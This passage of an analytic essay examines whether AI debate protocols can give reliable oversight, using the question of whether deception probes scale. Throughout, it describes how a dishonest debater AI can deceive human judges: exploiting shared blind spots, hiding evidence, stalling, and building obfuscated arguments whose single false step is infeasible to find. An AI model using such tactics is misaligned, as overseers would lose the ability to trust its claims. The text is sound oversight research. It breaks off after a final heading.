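The later theorems avoid these problems by assuming a human-judgement oracle. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the usual set-up. The oracle H returns a probability distribution over answers to a question, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. A procedure M consults H many times, typically as a tree with the human answers at its leaves. Running M in full would take far too much human time, but a debate lets the judge reach the same result while consulting H only a few times.

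For the claim about probes, M could be an enormous review in which well-informed people consider every relevant experiment, judge how much each one implies about larger models, and combine their judgements by fixed rules. If the theorem's other premises hold, the debate gives the answer that this review would have given, even though nobody will ever carry it out. The formal model defines the human answers as correct, so the theorem guarantees only that the debate agrees with an idealised form of human judgement.

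This assumption lets theorists separate the risk that the full review gives a bad answer from the risk that the debate doesn't reproduce the review's answer. The theorems rule out only the second. For evaluative questions, such as whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is adequate, agreement with careful human judgement may also be about as much as anyone could want.

A forecast is different, because the 2028 test will have a result whatever people thought beforehand. Suppose people consistently give too much weight to experiments on small models. The review then concludes that the probes will pass, and the debater who defends that conclusion counts as honest in the formal model. A debater who correctly predicts failure loses, so the verdict is wrong even though completeness and soundness both hold.

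### Nine judges and fifty leaves

How much human error matters depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose nine judges vote on a leaf statement, each wrong 5% of the time and independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least five of them are, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If errors are independent, a developer can make the verdict more reliable by hiring more judges.

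Now suppose a debate has 1,000 possible leaves and all nine judges share a blind spot that covers 50 of them. Each judge is again wrong on 5% of the leaves, but they are all wrong on the same ones, so on those leaves the vote is unanimous and wrong. A random leaf would fall outside the blind spot 95% of the time, but debaters don't choose leaves at random.

A dishonest Alice can build her argument so that its false part is a statement the judges wrongly accept. Bob then loses even though he correctly points to that statement. If Alice's claim is true, a dishonest Bob needs to find only one statement in her argument that the judges wrongly reject. Suppose the judges wrongly reject 5% of true statements, scattered at random. An argument that rests on 100 statements then contains at least one of these with a probability above 99%, and an argument that rests on 20 contains one about 64% of the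 time.

Real debaters may not know where judges' blind spots are, and not every false claim can be defended with an argument that exploits one. But training rewards debaters for winning, so they could learn to use such arguments even if nobody has listed those blind spots.

Judges may also lose some of the advantage they now have from knowing things that models do not. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had appeared to show that simple oversight protocols were effective. They found that the human evaluators had this advantage and that it had probably contributed to the good results. It shrinks as models become more capable.

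### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving proposes a partial remedy for blind spots that nobody can locate. It assumes that the human oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by a probability distribution μ. Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions with total weight at most ε under μ and replace the oracle's answers to them with any answers he likes.

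With 1,000 equally weighted leaves and ε set at 5%, Bob can overrule the judges on 50 leaves. If he is honest, he uses this power to correct their mistakes, so Alice can no longer win by relying on a false statement that the judges would wrongly accept. But a dishonest Bob can use it to overturn correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still succeeds no matter which fraction ε of the questions is judged wrongly.

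This condition makes some true claims much harder to defend. If Alice's argument needs all 100 of its leaves, Bob defeats it by overruling one. If she has 51 arguments that share no leaves, and each is enough to establish her claim, he can't defeat them all. The case for probes probably doesn't have that much redundancy, because most of the evidence depends on the same step from smaller models to larger ones. Irving's rule would then protect the judge from a false forecast but also stop Alice from winning with a true one.

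The choice of μ is also a problem, because μ could describe either the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, and these may be very different. Judges who are right on 95% of ordinary research questions could be wrong on nearly every question in a debate if the debaters concentrate on the other 5%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

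In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with the human ones. Irving suggested two methods. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with the ordinary ones gives some information about ε, as long as μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing" and that it sets ε by what keeps the system competitive.

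Wei Dai also gave an example in which the rule is useless. The human judge is replaced by an oracle that determines whether any given computer program halts, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the oracle on every one of them. The same could happen with probes. If μ covers research questions in general, those about whether probe results carry over to larger models might easily make up less than 5%. Bob could then overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice could win only by making her case without them. If μ covers only the leaves of this debate, Bob has less power, but the assumption that judges are right about 95% of those leaves is itself in doubt.

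Bob's set may also be far too large to write down. Irving's solution resembles the cross-examination of earlier copies. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asks it about each question separately, resetting it each time so that no answer can depend on another. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff overrules the judge too often. For this to work, Cliff may need to think through a very large part of the debate before the debate starts, and Irving did not know how to build up Cliff's knowledge gradually instead.

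### Two ways for a check to fail

Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes more directly. In their protocol, the person questioning the AI system accepts its claim after enough passed checks and rejects it after one failed check. Each check needs two error bounds:

- The false-pass bound, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
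- The execution bound, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.

In the worst case, every badly executed check passes. A false claim then fails only if the person executes the check correctly and the check exposes the flaw. Its probability of passing is therefore at most 1 − c(1 − q), where c is the probability that the person executes the check correctly and q is the probability that a correctly executed check misses the flaw. These probabilities multiply over successive checks, so a longer review makes a false claim less likely to survive, but it also gives a true claim more chances to fail by mistake.

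Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random will miss the violation 99% of the time. If the organiser also carries out only 90% of checks correctly, the probability that the bad schedule passes a check is at most 0.991, and it takes 332 passed checks to bring the probability of accepting it below 5%. A good schedule would have to pass the same 332 checks. With 90% reliability per check, the guaranteed probability of that is less than one in a trillion.

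Smaller checks can also work well. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify an AI system's answer to a matrix multiplication, both requiring the same total effort. The person either does the whole multiplication or carries out five short randomised checks, each of which, if done correctly, exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones.

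| Method | Wrong answers accepted, at most | Right answers accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five short checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The result depends on how difficult each task is for a person, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets. The example shows how much easier each part has to be than the whole. Because a true claim has to pass every short check, a person has to carry out each one correctly about 98.9% of the time to meet the targets, compared with 95% for the full multiplication.

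A debate that ends on one leaf avoids this build-up of errors because the opponent finds the flaw. It still needs an execution bound for that leaf. Zhang and colleagues require this bound to hold after any possible exchange, even if the AI system gives accurate answers in a form designed to make the person's check harder. A success rate averaged over people and tasks is therefore not evidence for such a bound.

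It is hard to see how to obtain either bound for the statement about the small model. The organiser can calculate q because there is a complete list of requirements to draw from, but nobody has such a list of the ways an experiment might be irrelevant to a larger model. The execution bound assumes there is a correct way to carry out the check, and nobody has described one for judging relevance.

In factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument, and a rule combines the judgements into a verdict. Saunders and colleagues ran experiments with this method in 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method caught some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

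Zhang and colleagues' own simulations suggest that a judge can fail to tell correct answers from incorrect ones when the questions are too hard for it. One AI system defended its answers to multiple-choice questions while a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the initially correct answers without a change and 15% of the incorrect ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. One explanation they offer is that Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Haiku was not following the formal protocol, so these results don't contradict the theorems, which require checks with known error bounds.

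### How far safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Choosing between two proposals differs from judging whether an experiment is relevant, but both require similar knowledge, including expectations about which techniques will carry over to new models.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

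The researchers agreed in 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. It was 68% in those cases, but they made up just 65 of the 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgements. They kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and used no proposal more than ten times. They estimate human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%. Many pairs combine proposals written for different questions, so Baig and colleagues often had to simulate a second opinion by taking one score from each of two researchers. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

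A benchmark can reasonably keep only the clearest cases, but a debate over a research claim can't, because the debaters have no reason to stop at a statement on which everyone confidently agrees. Agreement on disputed leaf statements may therefore be closer to 50% than to 77%. Even the 77% figure measures only agreement, which would rise if all ten researchers overrated the same kind of experiment.

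The researchers may also have needed more time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time could well raise agreement, especially where someone had misread the text.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause, based on transcripts of the discussions:

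| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
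| Other | 19% |

A good debate should be able to correct misreadings and point out earlier work. It helps less when two well-informed people disagree about how a technique will perform on a new model, because no measurement yet shows who is right. This is the largest category of disagreement, and it includes disagreement over whether a probe will generalise. When judges weigh importance and novelty differently, the problem is with the second premise instead, because they are applying different criteria.

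AI models did worse as judges. The best one tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Some of the errors came from models giving a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which they had been instructed not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs written for the same question.

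AI models can do much better when they are judged against a measured result instead of the researchers' opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the outcome was scored. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task. The two benchmarks test different skills, so scoring alone may not explain the gap. But Sherburn could compare each choice of experiments with the score it led to, whereas nobody can yet compare a judgement about the 2028 model with that model's test results.

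## Does a false conclusion about a body of research always rest on a false part?

In the debate about primes, Bob refuted Alice's false total by pointing out a false subtotal, without having to show the right total. Most debate protocols allow him only this kind of move, where he picks one of Alice's subclaims and the debate continues there. If Alice's conclusion is false but all her subclaims are true, Bob loses, because any subclaim he picks is true.

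The fourth premise is that every false claim has a false part. This holds for sums and for chains of deduction, where true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion. But a verdict drawn from many uncertain studies may be false even when all its parts are true.

### Agreeing on a rule first

In Li and colleagues' setup, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and answers each one. A rule that all parties accepted at the start then turns her subanswers into an answer to the claim. The rule must give the correct answer whenever all the subanswers are correct, so if the answer to the claim is wrong, at least one subanswer is wrong.

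The simplest rule is that the claim is true if every subclaim is true. Li and colleagues' main example uses a majority vote instead. To show that a statistical modelling assumption is justified, Alice says whether each published paper is correct and supports the assumption. The assumption counts as justified if most of the papers meet both conditions. Under this rule, Alice can reach a false verdict only by misdescribing some papers. But Li and colleagues simply suppose that people would believe the claim if most of the correct papers supported it. If the whole literature is mistaken in the same way, a debate under this rule can't reveal it.

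Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the rule itself can be disputed. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. In the first version, the researcher supplies a plan: find the studies, drop those with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine them with a particular statistical model. Bob can object that Alice wrongly excluded a study, and human raters then decide whether he is right, but he can't object to the statistical model because it is part of the instructions.

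In the second version, the researcher only asks the question. Alice has to write the plan and justify every step, and the debate covers her justification too. If she chooses a bad method of combining studies, her justification for it is now a false part that Bob can attack, but the raters have to be able to recognise that the method is bad.

### Ten papers that all report success

Suppose ten papers each report that probes worked in some test. Each paper would report success with probability 0.8 if the probe agenda scales and 0.4 if it doesn't, so one success doubles the odds that the agenda scales. If the papers are independent, ten successes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A reader who started at even odds ends up 99.9% sure that the agenda scales.

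Now suppose the ten papers share a framework. They all tested probes on models that researchers had instructed to lie, and they all assume that these lies look the same inside a model as the lies a more capable model would tell for its own reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong, and that if it is wrong, each paper reports success with probability 0.8 whether or not the agenda scales.

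If the agenda scales, the probability of ten successes is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 2.2%, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the framework is wrong. The ten successes therefore multiply the odds by about 5, and the reader should be 83% sure that the agenda scales.

| Papers, all reporting success | Factor if independent | Probability | Factor with a 20% doubt about the framework | Probability |
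|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 83% |

More papers of the same kind can never raise the factor above 5. The ten successes also raise the probability that the framework is wrong from 20% to 33%, because we would expect ten passes in a row if probes pass the test regardless.

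No paper misreported its result. Alice arguably overstated each paper's weight by counting it as a factor of 2, since a reader who doubts the framework should count a single success as a factor of 1.67. But if she used 1.67 for every paper, each of her ten statements would be correct on its own. Her only mistake would then be multiplying the factors, which still gives a combined factor of 165 and a probability of 99.4%.

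Irving and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty in 2018. In their game, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, and they called this "subtle" for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if Alice overstated it. That suggestion doesn't help with the ten papers, where Alice can state the right confidence in every point and still be far too confident overall.

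### Why research papers fail together

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in safety assessments. In their example, an AI agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how agents behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be overconfident even if every paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

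Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to three sources. AI agents that write papers share weights and training data, and may all have learned from the same flawed reward. Human reviewers share biases. Studies share assumptions and methods, whoever does them. Human science already has the last two problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make matters worse, partly because assessments will cite far more papers.

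Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique. Others appear only when three or more papers are considered together. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so there are far more groups to check than pairs. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence how training changes it, all the papers that assumed models couldn't do this fail at once.

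An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever picked them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a variation in which an agent produces a small number of new research outputs that capture what the whole literature found. The first agent's score depends on how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from these outputs. People could check the outputs much more easily than the full literature. But if the original papers share a mistaken framework, outputs that predict their conclusions well could easily repeat the mistake.

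Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols can't recombine correlated, probabilistic subtasks. They say debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. This is a fair description of the protocols covered so far. Li and colleagues' rules take yes-or-no answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow probabilities, but they treat each human response as an independent draw. Probability theory does allow a decomposition that handles correlated evidence correctly, but people would have difficulty judging its parts.

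### Adding the missing part

The obvious remedy is for Bob to make Alice add an eleventh subclaim, "the papers' errors are independent". That subclaim is false, so Bob can win by pointing to it.

An honest Alice, who wants to defend 83%, can't claim independence either. She has to say how the papers depend on each other, for example that there is a 20% chance that their shared assumption is wrong. Nearly everything then turns on that number:

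| Chance that the framework is wrong | Factor from ten successes | Probability that the agenda scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91 | 98.9% |
| 5% | 20 | 95% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 67% |

None of the ten papers measured this chance, and a judge can't find it by reading them more carefully. A judge who can't tell whether it is 5% or 20% also can't tell whether the remaining doubt about the agenda is 5% or 17%. That difference could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

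Alice could also avoid naming the framework. She could go through the papers in order and state how likely each one was to succeed if the agenda doesn't scale and all the earlier papers had succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right probability for all ten successes, whatever the correlations are. So if the product is wrong, at least one of the factors must be wrong, just as a wrong total of primes requires a wrong subtotal.

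In the example, the correct figures are 48% for the first paper, 53% for the second, 60% for the third and almost 80% for the tenth. If Alice treats the papers as independent and says 48% every time, Bob can challenge her figure for the tenth. The judge must then decide how likely a tenth success was in a world where the agenda doesn't scale but nine papers have already reported that probes work. The premise holds again, because Alice's figure for the tenth paper is false, but hardly anyone could judge that leaf statement with confidence.

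Safety engineers can record such dependences in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain statements with links showing which depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues note recent proposals to use these networks to map correlated evidence in safety cases. With a network, Bob could point to something specific, such as a missing link between two papers, but he would still have to convince the judge that the link belongs there. Irving and colleagues raised a related worry, that a debate may combine different lines of evidence correctly only if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning.

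### Plausible steps to an improbable result

Halving also fails for simulations with random steps, because a claim about the whole run can be false even when no single step is. If a process moves up or down with equal probability at each of 20 steps, Alice can claim that a run of 20 upward steps is typical. Bob can't call any single step false, but the whole run has a probability of less than one in a million.

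Irving and colleagues considered several answers. The question could specify the random numbers in advance. This makes the simulation deterministic and preserves the theorem, but they doubted that realistic AI systems could learn to play the resulting game. Bob could point to a statistic that develops implausibly, such as the number of upward steps, though they didn't believe that a suitable statistic always exists. He could also present a second plausible run with a different ending, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical run.

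Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved the problem in 2023 by no longer letting Alice choose the random outcomes. At each step, she states the probability of one of the two outcomes. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and that outcome occurs if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. As long as one of them chose at random, neither can control the result. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate at that step, and the judge compares her figure with repeated answers from human raters.

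Alice can now mislead the judge only by misstating a probability, so Bob again has a false part to find. But small misstatements could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires that if no step is off by more than some small amount, the final probability is off by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K². Any computation meets the requirement if K is about as large as the number of steps, but the protocol then saves no human effort. The protocol is most useful when K stays fixed as the computation gets longer.

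This doesn't solve the problem of the ten papers. The protocol draws new random numbers and human answers during the debate, but the papers' shared assumption was already right or wrong before the debate began. Asking more raters about each paper wouldn't change whether the assumption was right.

### Showing the judge only a few facts

Even when every statement in a debate is true, the debate can also mislead because the debaters leave out most of the evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple model of this. The world consists of a long list of facts, and the right answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater states an answer, then the two take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to N each. Lying doesn't help them, because the judge could check a disputed fact. The judge starts with accurate expectations about the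 world, updates them correctly on each fact, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

If the answer depends on at most N facts, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant fact, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the answer is yes only if N + 1 very unlikely statements are all true, and they are. Alice can show that N of them are true, but if Bob never mentions the last, the judge still thinks yes is practically impossible. Or suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 statements are true, when each is as likely to be true as false. If Bob never reveals the one Alice leaves out, the judge's estimate stays at 50%.

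Kovařík and Carey also show how a dishonest debater can stall. In a debate about probes, for example, Bob might reveal that some test examples had leaked into a probe's training data. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal that the researchers had repeated the test without those examples. If each such problem takes her several turns to answer, she may run out of turns before she presents her main evidence.

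The model works much better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. By Bayes' rule, their effects on the logarithm of the judge's odds then add up. Each success among the ten papers would add one unit (in base 2), and weighing evidence would be as simple as adding subtotals of primes. Each debater reveals the strongest evidence for their side first. The remaining error depends on how much stronger one side's unrevealed evidence is than the other's.

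That error can be large. Suppose forty independent papers test probes, with the same probabilities as before, and thirty report success. Each success doubles the odds that the agenda scales, and each failure divides them by three. If the judge starts at even odds, seeing all forty papers would raise the odds that it scales to about 18,000 to 1. But if each debater can reveal only five papers, the judge sees five successes and five failures and puts the probability at 12%, even though every revealed fact is true and the judge weighs each one correctly.

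The judge in this model ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A real judge would probably ask how many papers there were, and Alice could answer that thirty out of forty reported success. Bob could then challenge the count, and halving would settle it. Kovařík and Carey think such broader claims are critical to debate's success and suggest modeling them with Bayesian networks, but their formal results don't cover them. Irving and colleagues add that even a simple average over a large data set takes many rounds to dispute this way, and that the debaters need to name parts of the data in a way the judge understands.

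Kovařík and Carey also prove that a short debate can come close to the truth if each successive fact matters less in a known way. If the first fact accounts for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, and so on, 25 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1/32 of the total variation, even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of a fact. The ten papers don't fit this pattern well, because the most important fact is whether their framework is right, and neither debater can reveal it.

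They do offer one practical test, which is to change which debater speaks last. If this makes a big difference to the verdict, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a debate can also fail when the order makes no difference, as in the example with N + 1 unlikely facts, where the verdict is as wrong as it can be.

### Can Bob object to the whole argument?

Bob's trouble with the ten papers comes partly from the rule that he must name a false part. Without that rule, he could say that all ten depend on the same untested assumption. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski gives an argument for debate that allows such objections. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. This replaces the assumption of factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by breaking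 them into easier ones and combining the answers.

Demski illustrates this with someone who has found a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first replies that a friend would take the kitten. After each turn, the judge decides whether the latest reply defeats the one before it, so nobody has to divide the question into parts.

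This helps with the ten papers, because Bob can win with a true objection even though none of Alice's statements is false. But a dishonest Bob can raise the same objection against ten papers that really are independent, and the judge then has to decide whether it applies. One commenter on the post makes the general point that a flaw must be describable and the judge must also see that the description fits. Demski also accepts that debate in this version corrects the judge's mistakes but adds no computing power. The argument therefore naturally covers only NP, where the judge can check an answer directly once nobody is misleading them, and not all of PSPACE.

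Rohin Shah replied in the comments by distinguishing two versions of factored cognition. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or break it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer only needs to have a tree of subquestions in which a person can verify each step. The person must also never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are right, which is the fourth premise. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak version, together with debaters powerful enough to find the tree.

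Shah also argued that Demski's assumption about defeaters implies the weak version, because one can build a tree out of questions such as "What is the best defeater to this answer?" Demski offered a counterexample in which someone asks what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If Plato ate fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument of any size could establish it today. Shah replied that by a correct answer he meant the answer people would want from an AI system given what it knows, which in this case is that nobody can tell. Demski then pointed to problems in PSPACE, which have definite answers that this version of debate might still fail to find.

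According to Demski's summary of the exchange, Shah accepted that the assumption about defeaters doesn't seem to imply weak factored cognition. Demski, who had proposed a scoring rule that gives a debater one point for defeating an argument and takes away two for being defeated, conceded that the rule helps only under odd assumptions that make debate look doomed anyway. They also agreed that their main points had little to do with factored cognition. The exchange therefore leaves open whether research claims have suitable trees, but it shows that one can argue for debate without first assuming that they do.

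An example from Demski shows why many protocols make Bob name a false part. A player insists that 2 + 2 = 5. When asked which step of the correct argument is wrong, he says he doesn't know, but that his own argument proves there must be a mistake somewhere. If the rules let him continue with his own argument, he can keep extending it so that the debate never reaches the contradiction. Making him attack a particular step prevents this, but it also stops an honest Bob from objecting to the papers' shared framework unless Alice has already made a claim about it.

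Demski and Shah still disagreed about what gives honest debaters an advantage. Shah argued that at least some good arguments must have no convincing defeater, since otherwise nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest play. Demski thought it safer to assume that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, and hoped that misleading replies would at least be harder to find during training. After spelling this out, Demski was somewhat less confident in debate, because it is hard to establish how difficult a flaw or a lie is to find.

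## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument?

Bob has to know how many primes each half of a range contains before he can point to the half whose prime count is false. Theorem 1 assumes optimal play, which gives him this knowledge. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a false argument can contain a flaw that Bob has no feasible way to find.

Here, at least one step of Alice's argument is false, and Bob may be sure of that, but he doesn't know which step it is. This differs from the case of the ten papers, where Bob had nothing to point to because all ten were correct.

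### Physics debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. The researchers kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. When debaters combined true claims to give a false impression, the researchers added a standing question about which answer the claims really supported. But they found no rule that stopped a dishonest debater from building a long argument with errors in only a few steps, which an equally skilled opponent couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying.

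A judge could distrust any long argument that needs every step to be true, but honest arguments often had the same form. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half done. The two sides' probabilities for a single step were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

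Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater tells the judge that it is very unlikely to contain an error, and the other says that it probably contains one but can't point to it. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one, so checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the judge which kind it is.

### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. Alice picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She asserts it, argues that it supports her answer, and then defends both statements in the same way.

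Formal logic shows why this hides the error so well. There, "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on A. To defend them, she picks two more unsettled statements, B and C, and makes four claims:

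| What is actually the case | Alice's only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that exactly one of the four claims is false, but he can only give each a 25% chance of being false. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, and still only one is false. Even a judge who could check any claim perfectly would have only about a 10% chance of finding the false one by checking 100 at random.

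### "No factor in this interval"

The best-known example is that there are fast ways to show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2 to the power n − 1 by an odd prime n leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings and doesn't indicate what the factors are.

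Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that 8,051 is prime. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. So Alice claims that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 29, none from 30 to 59 and none from 60 to 89. Bob knows from the remainder that one of these claims is false, but not which one. Because 8,051 is small, he can try the candidates until he finds that 83 divides it.

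Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A computer can show in a fraction of a second that it is composite, but there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ whole numbers up to its square root. Alice needs almost no computing power to divide that range into intervals and write "no factor" next to each one. If Bob could always tell which of two intervals contains a factor, he could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. Refuting Alice at a named interval is therefore about as hard as factoring the number. Debate needs lies to be easier to refute than to tell, and in this case they are much harder to refute.

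Bob can make his own argument from the quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can then copy his complaint and say that some step of his proof must be wrong, though she can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect her reply to work in practice. Bob could explain that someone would probably have found an error in a short, well-understood proof, whereas a factor of RSA-2048 could easily stay hidden. The judge could also check his whole proof. But Bob's defence depends on the two arguments looking very different, which they didn't in the physics debates.

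The example also assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In December 2026, ABC News reported in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that protect information online. A few days earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* that the MIT researcher Yael Tauman Kalai thought a cryptographic result from Anthropic would not threaten today's encryption. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example, but the physics arguments didn't depend on factoring.

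### A thousand steps about probes

Suppose Alice defends the deadline version of the claim about probes with a 1,000-step technical argument. Many of the steps concern how models represent falsehoods and how those representations change as models grow. Bob expects the probe to fail because he has seen many detection methods work on small models and then stop working on larger ones. He therefore has reason to think that something in Alice's argument is wrong, but he can't tell from this which step to attack.

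If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being true, the chance that all 1,000 are true is about 90%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 37%. Alice and Bob can therefore disagree sharply about the conclusion while differing by less than a tenth of a percentage point on every step. The judge would have to tell 99.99% from 99.9% on a question about AI research. In that field, the safety researchers Baig and colleagues recruited agreed only about 77% of the time, even on the clearest comparisons.

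Research arguments are in some respects more exposed to this problem than mathematical ones. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can check whether an experiment's result carries over to a larger model. Research also involves many relevant statements that nobody can settle, which Alice's recipe needs. And experts often know things from experience that they can't turn into an argument. In the comments on *Debate update*, one researcher describes a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be reliable, but a judge can't check it.

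In other respects research arguments are safer. Someone trying to factor RSA-2048 may have nothing to show until they find a factor, but a wrong forecast about probes may produce evidence that Bob can look for with experiments, such as accuracy that falls as models grow. The comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate, include a related suggestion. When the task is to find the best of many options, Bob can usually expose a poor answer if he has more resources than Alice. A developer could therefore change which debater gets more resources and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers also often support a claim in several independent ways, so that one error doesn't defeat it.

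### Writing out every step

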